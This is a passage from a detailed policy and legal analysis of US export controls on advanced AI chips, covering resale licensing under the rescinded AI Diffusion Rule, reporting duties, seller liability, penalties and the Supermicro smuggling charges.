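The argument for wider reporting is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule, but will find it hard to spot such a country early if it receives no information about lawful resales there. BIS will now receive the most information about resales in the five listed countries, which gives smugglers a reason to use other countries. The Megaspeed investigation centers on where chips went after they reached Southeast Asia, and resale reports would at least show who last reported having them.

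A report also burdens the seller less than a license, because the seller does not have to wait for permission. Gayed, who calls the 2025 controls on AI models "central-planning overreach", describes the exclusion for American companies as "a clean carve-out" even though it requires monthly reports. BIS could offer Malaysian-owned buyers the same terms. It would still learn the buyer's name, but it could no longer block a bad sale in advance.

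Even the largest companies, however, have struggled with their existing duties. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. The license requirement probably caused more of this difficulty than the reporting duties did. Still, if Nvidia needs time to understand the November rule, a hosting company in Warsaw would have more trouble with a worldwide reporting duty.

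It might also get little help from the Commerce Department. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry, and proposes four steps to keep the compliance burden manageable. The uncertainty about 1 December is a small problem that BIS could solve by publishing an answer.

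Another objection is commercial. A buyer that must report to the US government every time it resells a server has one more reason to prefer a chip outside US control, if it can find one that is good enough. SIA (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association's comment on the rule that created the fabricators' reports, made a related point about trade policy in general, complaining that other governments were negotiating preferential market access for their companies while the United States had negotiated none.

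The paperwork itself would be cheap. If a resale report took the 29.7 minutes that the Bureau of Industry and Security allows for its general license application form, 10,000 reports a year would take:

10,000 × 29.7 ÷ 60 = 4,950 hours

That is about two and a half full-time jobs worldwide. Most of the cost would instead come from reaching small sellers who have never heard of BIS and paying officials to read their reports. The benefit is also uncertain, since a seller who knowingly supplies a smuggler is unlikely to report it truthfully. Without serial numbers, BIS could not reliably connect one owner's report to the next owner's.

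BIS already has a model for a narrower reporting duty. Twice a year, exporters of thermal imaging cameras must report certain unlicensed shipments of more than 100 cameras, with the serial number of each camera that has one. A similar rule for chips, extended to resales abroad, could exempt the Warsaw company's single server and still cover a sale of a hundred servers. Sellers could split large orders to stay below the limit, so BIS would have to add up a buyer's purchases over several months.

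## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have changed

The hosting company in Warsaw can sell its server to a Polish neighbor without a US license and without telling the US government. The AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's most ambitious attempt to keep track of AI chips after delivery, would have required a license for that sale. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies four months to prepare. BIS never enforced the rule and removed most of it in November 2026, but two parts remain in force. Many older guides still describe the rest as current law.

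### A license for every sale, anywhere

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had designed its earlier controls to keep even small numbers of chips from China and other restricted countries. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which contains the rule and BIS's reasons for it, targeted large numbers of chips everywhere else. BIS expected the most dangerous AI models to need clusters of many thousands of chips, so it wanted to control where companies built those clusters. It also cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover.

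The rule required a license to export, reexport or transfer 3A090.a chips, and servers containing them, "to or within any destination worldwide". It therefore covered local resales such as the one in Warsaw. For the weaker 3A090.b chips, BIS kept the older requirement based on Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

The rule also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced AI models, meaning the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. This control matters for resale because several of the rule's exceptions restricted the use of chips to train such models.

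The need for a license did not depend on the country, but the chance of getting one did:

| Group | Countries | Starting position for an application |
|---|---|---|
| Listed allies and partners | In Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy. Elsewhere: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand | Presumption of approval |
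| Restricted destinations | Macau and the D:5 countries | Presumption of denial |
| Everywhere else | For example Poland, Portugal, Israel, India, Malaysia and Brazil | Presumption of approval up to a country allocation, then denial |

BIS chose the 18 allies and partners because their governments had taken steps against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list, and Poland was not one of them. The hosting company in Warsaw would therefore have found it easier to sell its server to a German company in Berlin than to its neighbor in Warsaw.

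An applicant had to submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which could be conditional on the license. BIS would generally license no more chips than the order specified, and the license would normally last one year instead of four. A dealer could not get a license first and look for customers later. The applicant also had to add up the TPP of all the chips, which for the Warsaw server is:

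8 × 15,824 = 126,592 TPP

### The country allocations

Each country in the third group had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. In H100s that is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

The limit on licensed chips was the same for every country, so Malta could receive as many as India. BIS could as much as double the limit, to almost 100,000 H100s, for a country whose government gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips.

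The allocation did not limit the total number of chips in a country, because it excluded chips that arrived before 2025 and chips that a company received as a "national validated end user" or under the exception for manufacturers. BIS planned to publish how much of each allocation remained, based on the purchase orders in the applications.

The rule left unclear whether a server resold within the same country would be counted twice. BIS would stop counting a country's chips after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". This makes sense when a Polish company sells a server to Germany, because the server leaves Poland. If the company sells it to another company in Poland, the server stays, and the sale would need its own license. The regulation counted all TPP "licensed to each destination", which could include the local resale and so count the same server twice. The preamble mentioned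 only exports and reexports, which suggests that local resales would not count.

A single server was about 0.016 percent of Poland's allocation, so counting it twice would hardly have mattered. But once Poland had used up its allocation, BIS's policy was to deny further applications, and as written that policy also covered in-country transfers. The hosting company might then have been unable to sell a server to its neighbor because other Polish companies' imports had used up the allocation.

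### Sales among allies

A seller did not need to apply for a license if one of the rule's exceptions covered the sale. The broadest exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), allowed exports, reexports and in-country transfers to any company located in one of the 18 countries if its headquarters and ultimate parent were also in those countries or the United States. A German company could buy a server in Berlin under AIA, but the Berlin subsidiary of a Polish company could not.

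The seller had to tell the buyer the ECCN, get a one-time certificate from the buyer and state in writing with each shipment that the goods came under AIA. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the operative text, reproduces the certificate's wording. The buyer promised not to pass the chips to a company located or headquartered outside the listed countries without BIS's authorization. It also promised not to rent them to such a company for training models covered by 4E091.

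The certificate did not specify whether another license exception would count as BIS's authorization. A German owner that later wanted to sell its server to a company in Prague would have had to decide whether it could rely on an exception or had promised to ask BIS first.

The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a cumulative TPP of 253,000,000, or about 16,000 H100s. If one German company had sold a used server to another, the seller would have kept a signed certificate on file, but BIS would not have heard of the sale.

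### Small orders

LPP (Low Processing Performance) was for smaller orders in every country except Macau and the D:5 countries. It let a company receive up to 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year from all its suppliers together:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,699.9 H100s

The ceiling is usually given as 1,700 H100s, although on these figures 1,700 chips would exceed it by 800 TPP. If the H100s came in servers of eight, a company could receive 212 servers, or 1,696 chips. Because the ceiling was set in TPP, it allowed far fewer of the newer chips. Six of Nvidia's GB300 racks contain 432 chips and total 25,920,000 TPP, and a seventh rack would exceed the ceiling.

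BIS applied the ceiling to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries. Before shipping, the seller had to get a certificate that the buyer had not used up its allowance, then send BIS a copy within 30 days after shipment. For shipments of about 3,200,000 TPP (26 H100 servers) or more, the seller also had to notify BIS beforehand. A buyer that reached the annual ceiling had to report it.

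LPP did not cover in-country transfers. The hosting company in Warsaw could have used it to sell a server to a company in Prague, but not to another company in Warsaw. BIS also excluded sales through distributors, so the exception would not have helped with the Malaysian dealer, whose customers were the real buyers.

The drafting created two more problems for resellers. The list of eligible products left out servers classified under 5A002.z, even though the buyer's certificate included them. Section 740.2, which restricts all license exceptions, also did not list LPP among the exceptions allowed for controlled AI chips in D:1 and D:4 countries such as Kazakhstan. LPP's own terms, however, excluded only Macau and D:5 countries. A seller in Warsaw with a buyer in Almaty would have been unwise to rely on LPP before BIS resolved the contradiction.

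### Factories, warehouses and gaming cards

Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), the exception for chipmakers and assemblers that is still in force, was limited to private companies. The finished goods had to be for customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and manufacturers could not use the chips to train AI models.

Companies using ACM had to keep a count of the chips that entered and left each facility and update it at least every six months. They did not have to send the count to BIS.

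ACM covered storage before delivery, so a dealer could argue that its warehouse qualified. The Malaysian dealer would have had trouble with the condition on final customers, because a supplier cannot easily establish that chips are for buyers outside China if the dealer won't name the buyers.

The worldwide requirement also covered gaming graphics cards powerful enough to fall under 3A090.a. BIS therefore extended the existing license exception ACA to sales in all countries except Macau and those in Country Group D:5, and excluded companies based in those places. Without that change, a computer shop in Warsaw would have needed a US license to sell some of its fastest gaming cards.

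### Validated data centers

Companies that wanted more chips than LPP allowed could apply to become validated end users. BIS examines a company once and then lets suppliers ship to its approved data centers without a license for each order. BIS opened the program to data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule divided it in two.

**Universal validated end users (UVEUs)** had to have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 allies and partners. A single authorization let them build data centers anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. A UVEU could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies and partners, and at most 7 percent in any single country outside that group. An American UVEU also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

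Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in countries such as Poland, Malaysia and Brazil, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

Because the limits were percentages, selling chips in the United States could affect what a company was allowed to do abroad. If the company had its full 70,000 H100s in Malaysia and then sold 100,000 in Texas, its total would fall to 900,000 and Malaysia's share would rise to 7.8 percent. The rule barred a company from transferring or installing more than 7 percent, so the sale in Texas might not have been a violation, but the company probably could not have added another server in Malaysia afterward.

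**National validated end users (NVEUs)** could come from any country except Macau and those in Country Group D:5, and needed a separate authorization for each country in which they operated. Each NVEU had a separate ceiling in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS set the ceilings about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected developers of the most advanced models to need.

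These ceilings applied to all the chips the company had installed but not to those it had resold, so an NVEU at its limit could make room for new chips by selling old ones. That would have increased the supply of used servers in countries where each local resale needed a license.

Neither authorization covered ordinary resale. A validated company could use the chips in its own approved data centers and move them between those sites, but it needed a separate authorization to transfer them to anyone else. A UVEU also had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips from one country to another and 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed validated status, so an owner could not hand its servers to a new operator that lacked it.

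The possibilities after delivery differed widely:

| How the holder got its chips | Moving them to its own sites | Reselling them | Renting them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA | Within and between the listed countries | To companies located and based in those countries | Not for training 4E091 models for companies from elsewhere |
| LPP | In the same country for the same use; a move abroad was a new reexport | Abroad under LPP if the buyer had room below its ceiling; locally only with another authorization | No limit specific to LPP, though the end-use controls applied |
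| ACM | To another factory or warehouse that met the terms | To the final user only with another authorization | No |
| UVEU | Between approved sites, within the percentages | Only with another authorization | Not for training 4E091 models for companies from outside the listed countries |
| NVEU | Between approved sites in the same country | Only with another authorization | The same limit, and BIS received a customer list |

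The limits on renting were looser in one respect than the present control on data centers. The conditions for validated data centers expressly allowed customers to rent chips for running AI models rather than training them. A UVEU in Malaysia could have rented 5,000 H100s to a commercial company in Beijing for that purpose, unless another restriction applied. Since November 2026, renting out that many H100s has required a license, because it is more than six times the threshold.

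### Inventories and security

Validated data centers had to report far more than companies using the exceptions. Each January and July, they had to send BIS an inventory of the chips they had received, with the dates of receipt. NVEUs also had to list their current customers. Reexporters had to report the name and address of each validated data center they supplied, and the quantity and value of the chips, on the same schedule.

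The rule would have required the validated company to file a second set of reports each February and August. The company would have had to account for its chips by facility, including those it had bought, installed or transferred, and name the companies that received any transferred chips. It would also have had to include chips lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale. These reports would have covered a server's departure, which today's § 743.10 reports can miss.

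NVEU applicants also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times", the time a signal takes to travel from the data center to a nearby secure server and back. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of two milliseconds proves that the machine answering is within 300 kilometers of that server. This check requires no site visit, but it works only if the machine reliably identifies itself. Otherwise, an operator could sell the chips and leave an ordinary server in place to respond instead.

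The security conditions followed the chips from shipment to disposal:

- **In transit:** The company had to keep a record of who held the chips, inspect them on arrival and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days.
- **In the building:** Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
- **Computer security:** An approved outside assessor had to confirm each year that the data center met a demanding US government standard, FedRAMP High.
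- **Staff and owners:** The company had to vet people with unescorted access and report all but very small stakes held by companies from Macau or a D:5 country.
- **At the end:** It needed verifiable procedures for wiping and disposing of chips.

BIS deferred some of the computer security and staffing conditions until January 2026. A large cloud company might have met most of the list already. The hosting company in Warsaw, with one server, would not have applied, and the company in Lisbon, with 1,000 H100s, could have stayed under the LPP ceiling. BIS would therefore have tracked the largest owners in the most detail, and its only records of smaller companies that resold equipment would have been certificates and license applications.

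### The same resale under three sets of rules

Suppose the hosting company sells its server to a Polish-owned company in Warsaw that will use it for ordinary business software:

| | December 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **License** | None | Needed, because AIA did not extend to Poland and LPP did not cover in-country transfers | None |
| **Record** | The sale documents for five years, if Part 762 applies to the seller | The same, plus the license and the records supporting the application | As in December 2024 |
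| **Report** | None | The license application, plus any report that the license required | None |

Removing the AI Diffusion Rule restored the earlier position for this sale, but the result is different for other sales. The next table applies if the server falls under 4A090 and, except in the last row, neither the buyer nor its planned use raises a separate problem.

| Sale of one server with eight H100s | December 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
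|---|---|---|---|
| German company to its neighbor in Berlin | No license | No license, under AIA | No license |
| Warsaw to a Czech company in Prague | No license | No license, under LPP | No license |
| Warsaw to a Malaysian company for its own use | No license | No license, under LPP | License |
| Johor to a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur | No license | License | License |
| Johor to an American-owned data center in Malaysia | No license | License, with approval presumed | No license, if the seller reports |
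| Warsaw to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore | License | License | License |

For a small shipment from Warsaw to Malaysia, the current law is stricter than the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule it replaced. The AI Diffusion Rule had a broad requirement with an exception for small orders. The November 2026 rule names only five additional countries but has no general exception for small orders there. The current law is less strict for the sale in Johor to an American-owned data center, because the seller can send a report instead of getting the license that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required.

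### Eighteen months on the books

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for BIS, told the agency not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI diffusion rule* (2025). His instruction covered the license and compliance requirements due to begin on 15 May, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

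BIS promised to formalize the decision with a notice in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement rule, but it did neither quickly. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported only that the replacement would come "in the future". The text of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

During that time, a company in Warsaw that looked up § 742.6 would have found that it needed a license to sell a server to its neighbor. It could learn that BIS did not expect it to apply for one only from an announcement outside the regulations. License Exceptions AIA and LPP also remained in the regulations, but they were of little use for chip sales while BIS was not enforcing the worldwide license requirement.

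The announcement also left doubt about older duties that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten, such as the headquarters rule, which BIS did not address until its guidance of 31 May 2026. If BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and restored the older text, it would have avoided much of that confusion.

The November 2026 rule removed the worldwide requirement and most of what came with it, including AIA, LPP and ECCN 4E091. In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That is some reassurance for anyone who sold a server in Warsaw without a license in 2025, because the text in force at the time required one.

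BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. Manufacturers can still use ACM, which matters more now that chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, where there are electronics factories, need licenses. The direct-product rule for AI chips also still applies worldwide. The validated end-user program for data centers predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so a company interested in it would need to check the current § 748.15 to see how much of the program remains and whether the 2025 conditions still apply.

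### The arguments over tracking resales

BIS's main argument for the worldwide requirement was that license applications would tell it the chips' location, end user and planned use before they moved. Under the headquarters rule, a seller must first discover that its buyer has a Chinese parent, and BIS may learn of the sale only if the seller makes that discovery. A worldwide requirement would have let BIS check the ownership itself, with access to intelligence that a foreign reseller does not have.

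The AI Diffusion Rule would also have left smugglers no unlisted country to buy chips in, whereas the present list covers only five countries. BIS argued that exporting the most advanced AI technology carries some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer is a validated company in an allied country.

The license requirement would have helped less with resales than with first deliveries. BIS can refuse to license a supplier's shipment, but a dealer who already has the chips can sell them without applying. The requirement would have made such a sale unlawful whatever the dealer knew about the buyer. BIS would still have had to find out about the sale, and the rule required inventories, which might reveal missing chips, only from validated data centers.

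When BIS withdrew the rule, it cited industry concerns that the restrictions were suppressing innovation and hindering access to foreign markets, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2025). It also cited harm to US diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Nextgov reported that companies such as Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, and Morrison Foerster describes protests from US partners and allies.

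Nvidia had a commercial interest in selling more chips, but the objections also apply to resale. A server is worth less as an investment and as loan collateral if its owner cannot easily sell it. A Polish owner would have needed a license for every local buyer, and Poland's allocation might have run out before the owner wanted to sell. A German owner could have sold to another German company with a certificate. The American list would have created this difference even though both countries belong to the European Union's single market.

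The exclusion of in-country transfers from LPP is the hardest part of the rule to defend. BIS described the quantities allowed under LPP as too small to present significant national security risks. On that basis, the rule would have let a Polish company import 212 H100 servers in a year, but the company would have needed a license to sell one of them to another company in Poland. BIS may have wanted to stop companies from importing chips under separate allowances and then combining them in one large cluster. It could have prevented that by counting local purchases toward the buyer's annual ceiling and requiring the same certificate as for imports. BIS would then have received a report of the Polish sale, and the parties would not have had to wait for a license.

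## Liability when a later sale breaks the rules

Suppose the hosting company in Warsaw lawfully sells its server to a firm in Prague, and a year later the Prague firm ships it to a buyer in Shenzhen without the required license. The Prague firm, as the reexporter, is liable for the shipment. Under BIS's *Part 764*, which covers enforcement of the EAR, others in the chain may also be liable, depending on what they did and usually on what they knew.

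### Who is liable

The basic ban on acting without a required license does not mention knowledge. BIS can therefore seek a civil penalty from the Prague firm even if the firm honestly misread the country list. A seller's knowledge matters more where the license requirement itself depends on it, as the control on data centers does. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the accused acted willfully.

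| Party | When it is liable for the shipment to Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| Prague firm | If it shipped without a required license, even by mistake |
| Buyer in Shenzhen | If it bought or used the server knowing of the violation, or helped to arrange it |
| Freight forwarder or bank | If it transported or financed the server knowing of the violation |
| Hosting company in Warsaw | If it knew of the plan when it sold the server, or otherwise caused or aided the violation |
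| Original American supplier | On the same terms as the hosting company |

The provision on causing or aiding a violation does not contain the word "knowledge" either. If the hosting company gave the Prague firm the wrong ECCN, and the firm relied on it in deciding it needed no license, BIS could argue that the hosting company helped cause the violation. An ordinary lawful sale is not enough for liability, since BIS has said that an export does not cause a later reexport by someone else.

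A buyer can also be liable for what it tells the seller. Part 764 prohibits false statements to the US government, including those made "indirectly through any other person", so a dealer that invents an end user breaks the rules when the seller copies the name into a license application. The seller is in a much better position if it had no reason to doubt the name.

### General Prohibition Ten

Most of the ten general prohibitions in BIS's *Part 736* concern shipping without a required license. Under General Prohibition Ten, § 736.2(b)(10), a person who knows that a violation connected with an item has occurred or is about to occur may not buy, sell, use, store, lend, finance, transport, dispose of or service the item, among other things. No license exception overrides this ban. Section 764.2(e) repeats the ban and extends it to negotiations, so a broker who never handles the server can also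 violate it.

The November 2026 rule amended neither Part 736 nor Part 764.

The prohibition is hardest on an owner who did nothing wrong. Suppose the company in Lisbon bought twenty used servers from a dealer, and an audit two years later finds evidence that two came from a shipment a smuggler had diverted with forged papers. The company did not break General Prohibition Ten while it was unaware of this. Once it knows, it may not use the two servers, sell them, send them to a recycler, or even store them switched off.

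One option is for the company to notify BIS's Office of Export Enforcement of the violation and ask for permission to continue. Anyone may do this, including an owner who had no part in the original offense. The request must describe how and when the violation occurred, the items and their value, everyone who needs the permission, and what they want to do. Section 764.5(g) sets no deadline for BIS to answer, so the company should ask at once and explain what it is doing with the machines in the meantime.

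The other way is to send the servers back to the United States, which requires only a notification. After that, the company can deal with them like any other goods under the EAR. The wording refers to the "return" of unlawfully exported items, so it does not clearly cover servers that came from Mexico and were never in the United States. The company should get permission before sending those.

Permission to use a server does not automatically include permission to resell it, and the ban still applies to a sale made without permission. If a sale in Lisbon would need a license, the company must apply for one and mention the earlier violation. If the sale would otherwise need no license, the company can ask BIS to confirm that it may go ahead without one.

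BIS's May 2026 assurance to bona fide data centers helps owners whose chips arrived during the year of confusion over the headquarters rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips companies had exported during that year. The assurance does not clearly cover servers that a smuggler diverted with forged papers, because their diversion had nothing to do with that confusion.

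A buyer of used servers can reduce the risk by asking the seller for the earlier invoices and any license before paying. This check will not expose a good forgery, but a seller who has no papers for a machine that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars should have to explain why.

### How BIS shows what a seller knew

A seller's knowledge that a buyer will break the law includes awareness that this is highly probable. Sellers rarely put that knowledge in writing, so BIS usually has to infer it from what the seller saw and how it reacted.

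Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, in a supplement to Part 732, a seller that notices a warning sign, or "red flag", has a duty to inquire about the end use, end user or final destination. If the answers resolve the concern, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should abandon it or submit the facts to BIS in a license application. If there are no red flags, the seller may rely on what the customer tells it.

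The same guidance warns against "self-blinding". A company may not tell its sales staff to avoid discussing end users so that it can later claim ignorance. Leaving a worrying email with a junior employee doesn't help either, because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. The November 2026 rule amended Part 732, so sellers should use the current version of the supplement.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued on 13 May of that year, lists eleven more red flags specific to AI chips. Those most likely to come up in a resale are:

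- The buyer has little or no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- Nobody will say where the servers will run, or where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The consignee is a freight forwarder, mail center or other business with no use for large numbers of AI servers.
- The address belongs to a virtual office or law firm, or is close to that of a company on a US restricted-party list.
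- The data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space.
- A company that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users are not based in China.

The Malaysian dealer that refuses to name its customers raises at least one of these red flags. BIS suggests asking resellers for their next customer's name and address, and regards unwillingness to answer such questions as a possible red flag.

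Other items on the list are much weaker evidence. BIS counts it as a red flag if the customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began. This is true of a smuggler's new shell company, but also of most startups that have entered the AI business since then. Even a long-established firm that used only Nvidia's V100 before that date would raise this flag, because the V100 is too weak to count. A seller that refused every customer with this flag would lose many honest ones. The flag is a better reason to check the company's ownership and ask for its business license, which BIS also recommends for new customers.

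BIS also advises sellers to get a signed certificate of the end user and end use, and a statement from the data center that it can run the equipment. It calls site visits or independent audits good practice. These are recommendations, and a company that already has adequate checks need not replace its own. A site visit is easy when selling a single server to a known company nearby, but visiting a buyer in another country could cost more than the profit on the sale.

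BIS's proposed additional scrutiny of data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers is one recommendation that is now out of date. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power roughly 980 of them. The data center control that BIS added in November 2026 applies from the 95th server rented to restricted customers, and 95 of these H100 servers draw less than one megawatt. A seller that still used 10 megawatts as its cutoff would miss many data centers that can exceed the new threshold.

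The guidance also describes a restriction with no such threshold. A license may be necessary if the seller knows that a buyer will use the chips to train an AI model for a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The restriction can apply to chips already in a data center when their use changes. US persons may also need a license to support such training, even if they supply no chips.

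BIS can sometimes give companies knowledge of a violation by publishing what it knows. In May 2025 it issued guidance on how General Prohibition Ten applies to advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend processors, which it believed had probably been made in violation of the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as conferring BIS's own knowledge on industry. BIS could publish a similar notice about a batch of diverted Nvidia servers, and an owner would then find it difficult to claim that it didn't know where its servers came from.

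### After delivery

A seller that made reasonable checks, resolved any red flags and delivered the server has no general duty to monitor it afterward. The hosting company in Warsaw does not have to visit the Prague firm each year, ask for usage logs or require notice of a resale. It also has no general duty to report a violation by the Prague firm, although BIS invites such reports. A license may impose continuing duties, and the seller must still keep its records and file any report the sale required.

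Information the seller learns after the sale affects what it may do next. If the Prague firm asks for a replacement power supply to be delivered to Shenzhen, the request is a red flag. The hosting company should find out where the server is before sending the part or giving technical help, because servicing an unlawfully reexported server can violate General Prohibition Ten. Learning about the reexport a year later does not make the original sale unlawful.

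A supplier with thousands of customers is most likely to discover that a server has moved through its warranty and support departments, and under this rule each discovery can restrict what the supplier may do for the customer. Closing off that information to avoid the restriction would be self-blinding.

### Fines and prison terms

The Export Control Reform Act sets the civil maximum for each violation at a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was $300,000 when Congress passed the act in 2018. The Commerce Department adjusts it for inflation, and set it at $374,474 in January 2025. A company facing a penalty should check for a later adjustment. At that figure, the transaction value determines the maximum for any sale above:

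$374,474 ÷ 2 = $187,237

A used server sold for $150,000 therefore carries a maximum of $374,474, and one sold for $250,000 a maximum of $500,000.

Each criminal violation carries a maximum fine of $1,000,000 and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Willfully attempting or conspiring to break the rules carries the same maximum penalties, so prosecutors do not need to prove that a shipment was completed.

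BIS seldom has to start at the civil maximum. Its penalty guidelines, which CustomsMobile reproduces, allow it to close a case with no action or a warning letter. If BIS does seek a fine, the starting amount depends on whether the violation was egregious and whether the company disclosed it. For an unlawful sale worth $200,000, the starting amounts are:

| | Company disclosed it | Company did not disclose it |
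|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $100,000 | Up to $200,000 |
| Egregious | Up to $200,000 | Up to $400,000 |

BIS then adjusts the amount for other factors, such as the company's compliance program and cooperation. If the unlawful transaction was a lease, the guidelines generally use the value of the lease instead of the price of the server.

### Voluntary disclosure

To get credit for disclosing a violation, a company must tell BIS before any US agency has both learned substantially the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry. Senior management must authorize the disclosure. For a significant violation, the company sends a short notice first and a full account within 180 days. BIS recommends that the company review the previous five years, but promises no credit for violations that the review misses.

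Disclosure remains voluntary, but BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A company that finds such a violation and doesn't report it can therefore end up worse off than one that never looked, which gives firms that suspect a problem a reason not to investigate. BIS would presumably respond that a firm that avoids looking is blinding itself.

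Disclosure does not give immunity. BIS can still refer the case to the Department of Justice, which decides for itself how much weight to give the disclosure. The full account must also identify everyone involved, so a reseller that discloses its own mistake will usually expose its buyer too.

A disclosing company must also consider General Prohibition Ten, because it now knows that a violation may have occurred. If the hosting company discovers that it sold a server to Malaysia without a license, it should disclose the sale and, at the same time, ask for permission to keep supporting the server. The permission would cover future work on the server but would not excuse the sale.

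### Measures against companies abroad

Under its rules of procedure, BIS can start a civil case against a foreign company by sending a charging letter by courier to the company's last known address. Collecting a fine is much harder if the company has no assets in the United States, so the company's need for American technology gives BIS more leverage than a fine does.

A denial order can bar a company from taking part in transactions involving goods subject to the EAR, and bar everyone else from supplying those goods to it. A supplier in Germany that ignores the order commits its own violation. Under such an order, the hosting company in Warsaw could lose access to new servers, replacement chips and spare parts. BIS can also issue a temporary order to prevent an imminent violation, usually for up to 180 days at first, and can renew it.

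Adding a company to the Entity List has a similar effect, although suppliers can apply for licenses. BIS warned in its May 2025 guidance that it may list foreign parties, which could include data center operators, for acting against US national security interests even if they have broken no rule. One of its examples is training AI models for companies based in China when the models could support military intelligence.

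These measures are most effective against established companies that expect to buy more American equipment. A shell company set up for a single purchase has little to lose from either.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent case involves servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against company co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Steven Chang, and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors allege that they sold servers with advanced Nvidia chips to buyers in China through a company in Southeast Asia. The servers, often assembled in the United States, allegedly went first to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company, which sent them on.

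According to Converge Digest, the indictment covers about $2.5 billion in server purchases in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say about $510 million of US-assembled systems went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The $510 million covers only those few weeks, though some reports treat it as the total that reached China.

eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* lists three charges: conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, with a maximum of 20 years in prison, and conspiracies to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, with a maximum of five years each. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which also included conspiracy to obstruct justice, as China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reported. Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super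 Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. His trial may not begin until March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

Fortune (2026) reported that Supermicro is not a defendant and has said it is cooperating. In 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid a $150,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge Liaw in that case.

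The case also shows the limits of relying on inspections. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used false records, staged inspections and thousands of dummy servers to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff and US officials. If so, an inspector making the kind of site visit BIS recommends could have seen what looked like the right number of machines. To detect the deception, the inspector would have had to check that the servers were genuine and running.

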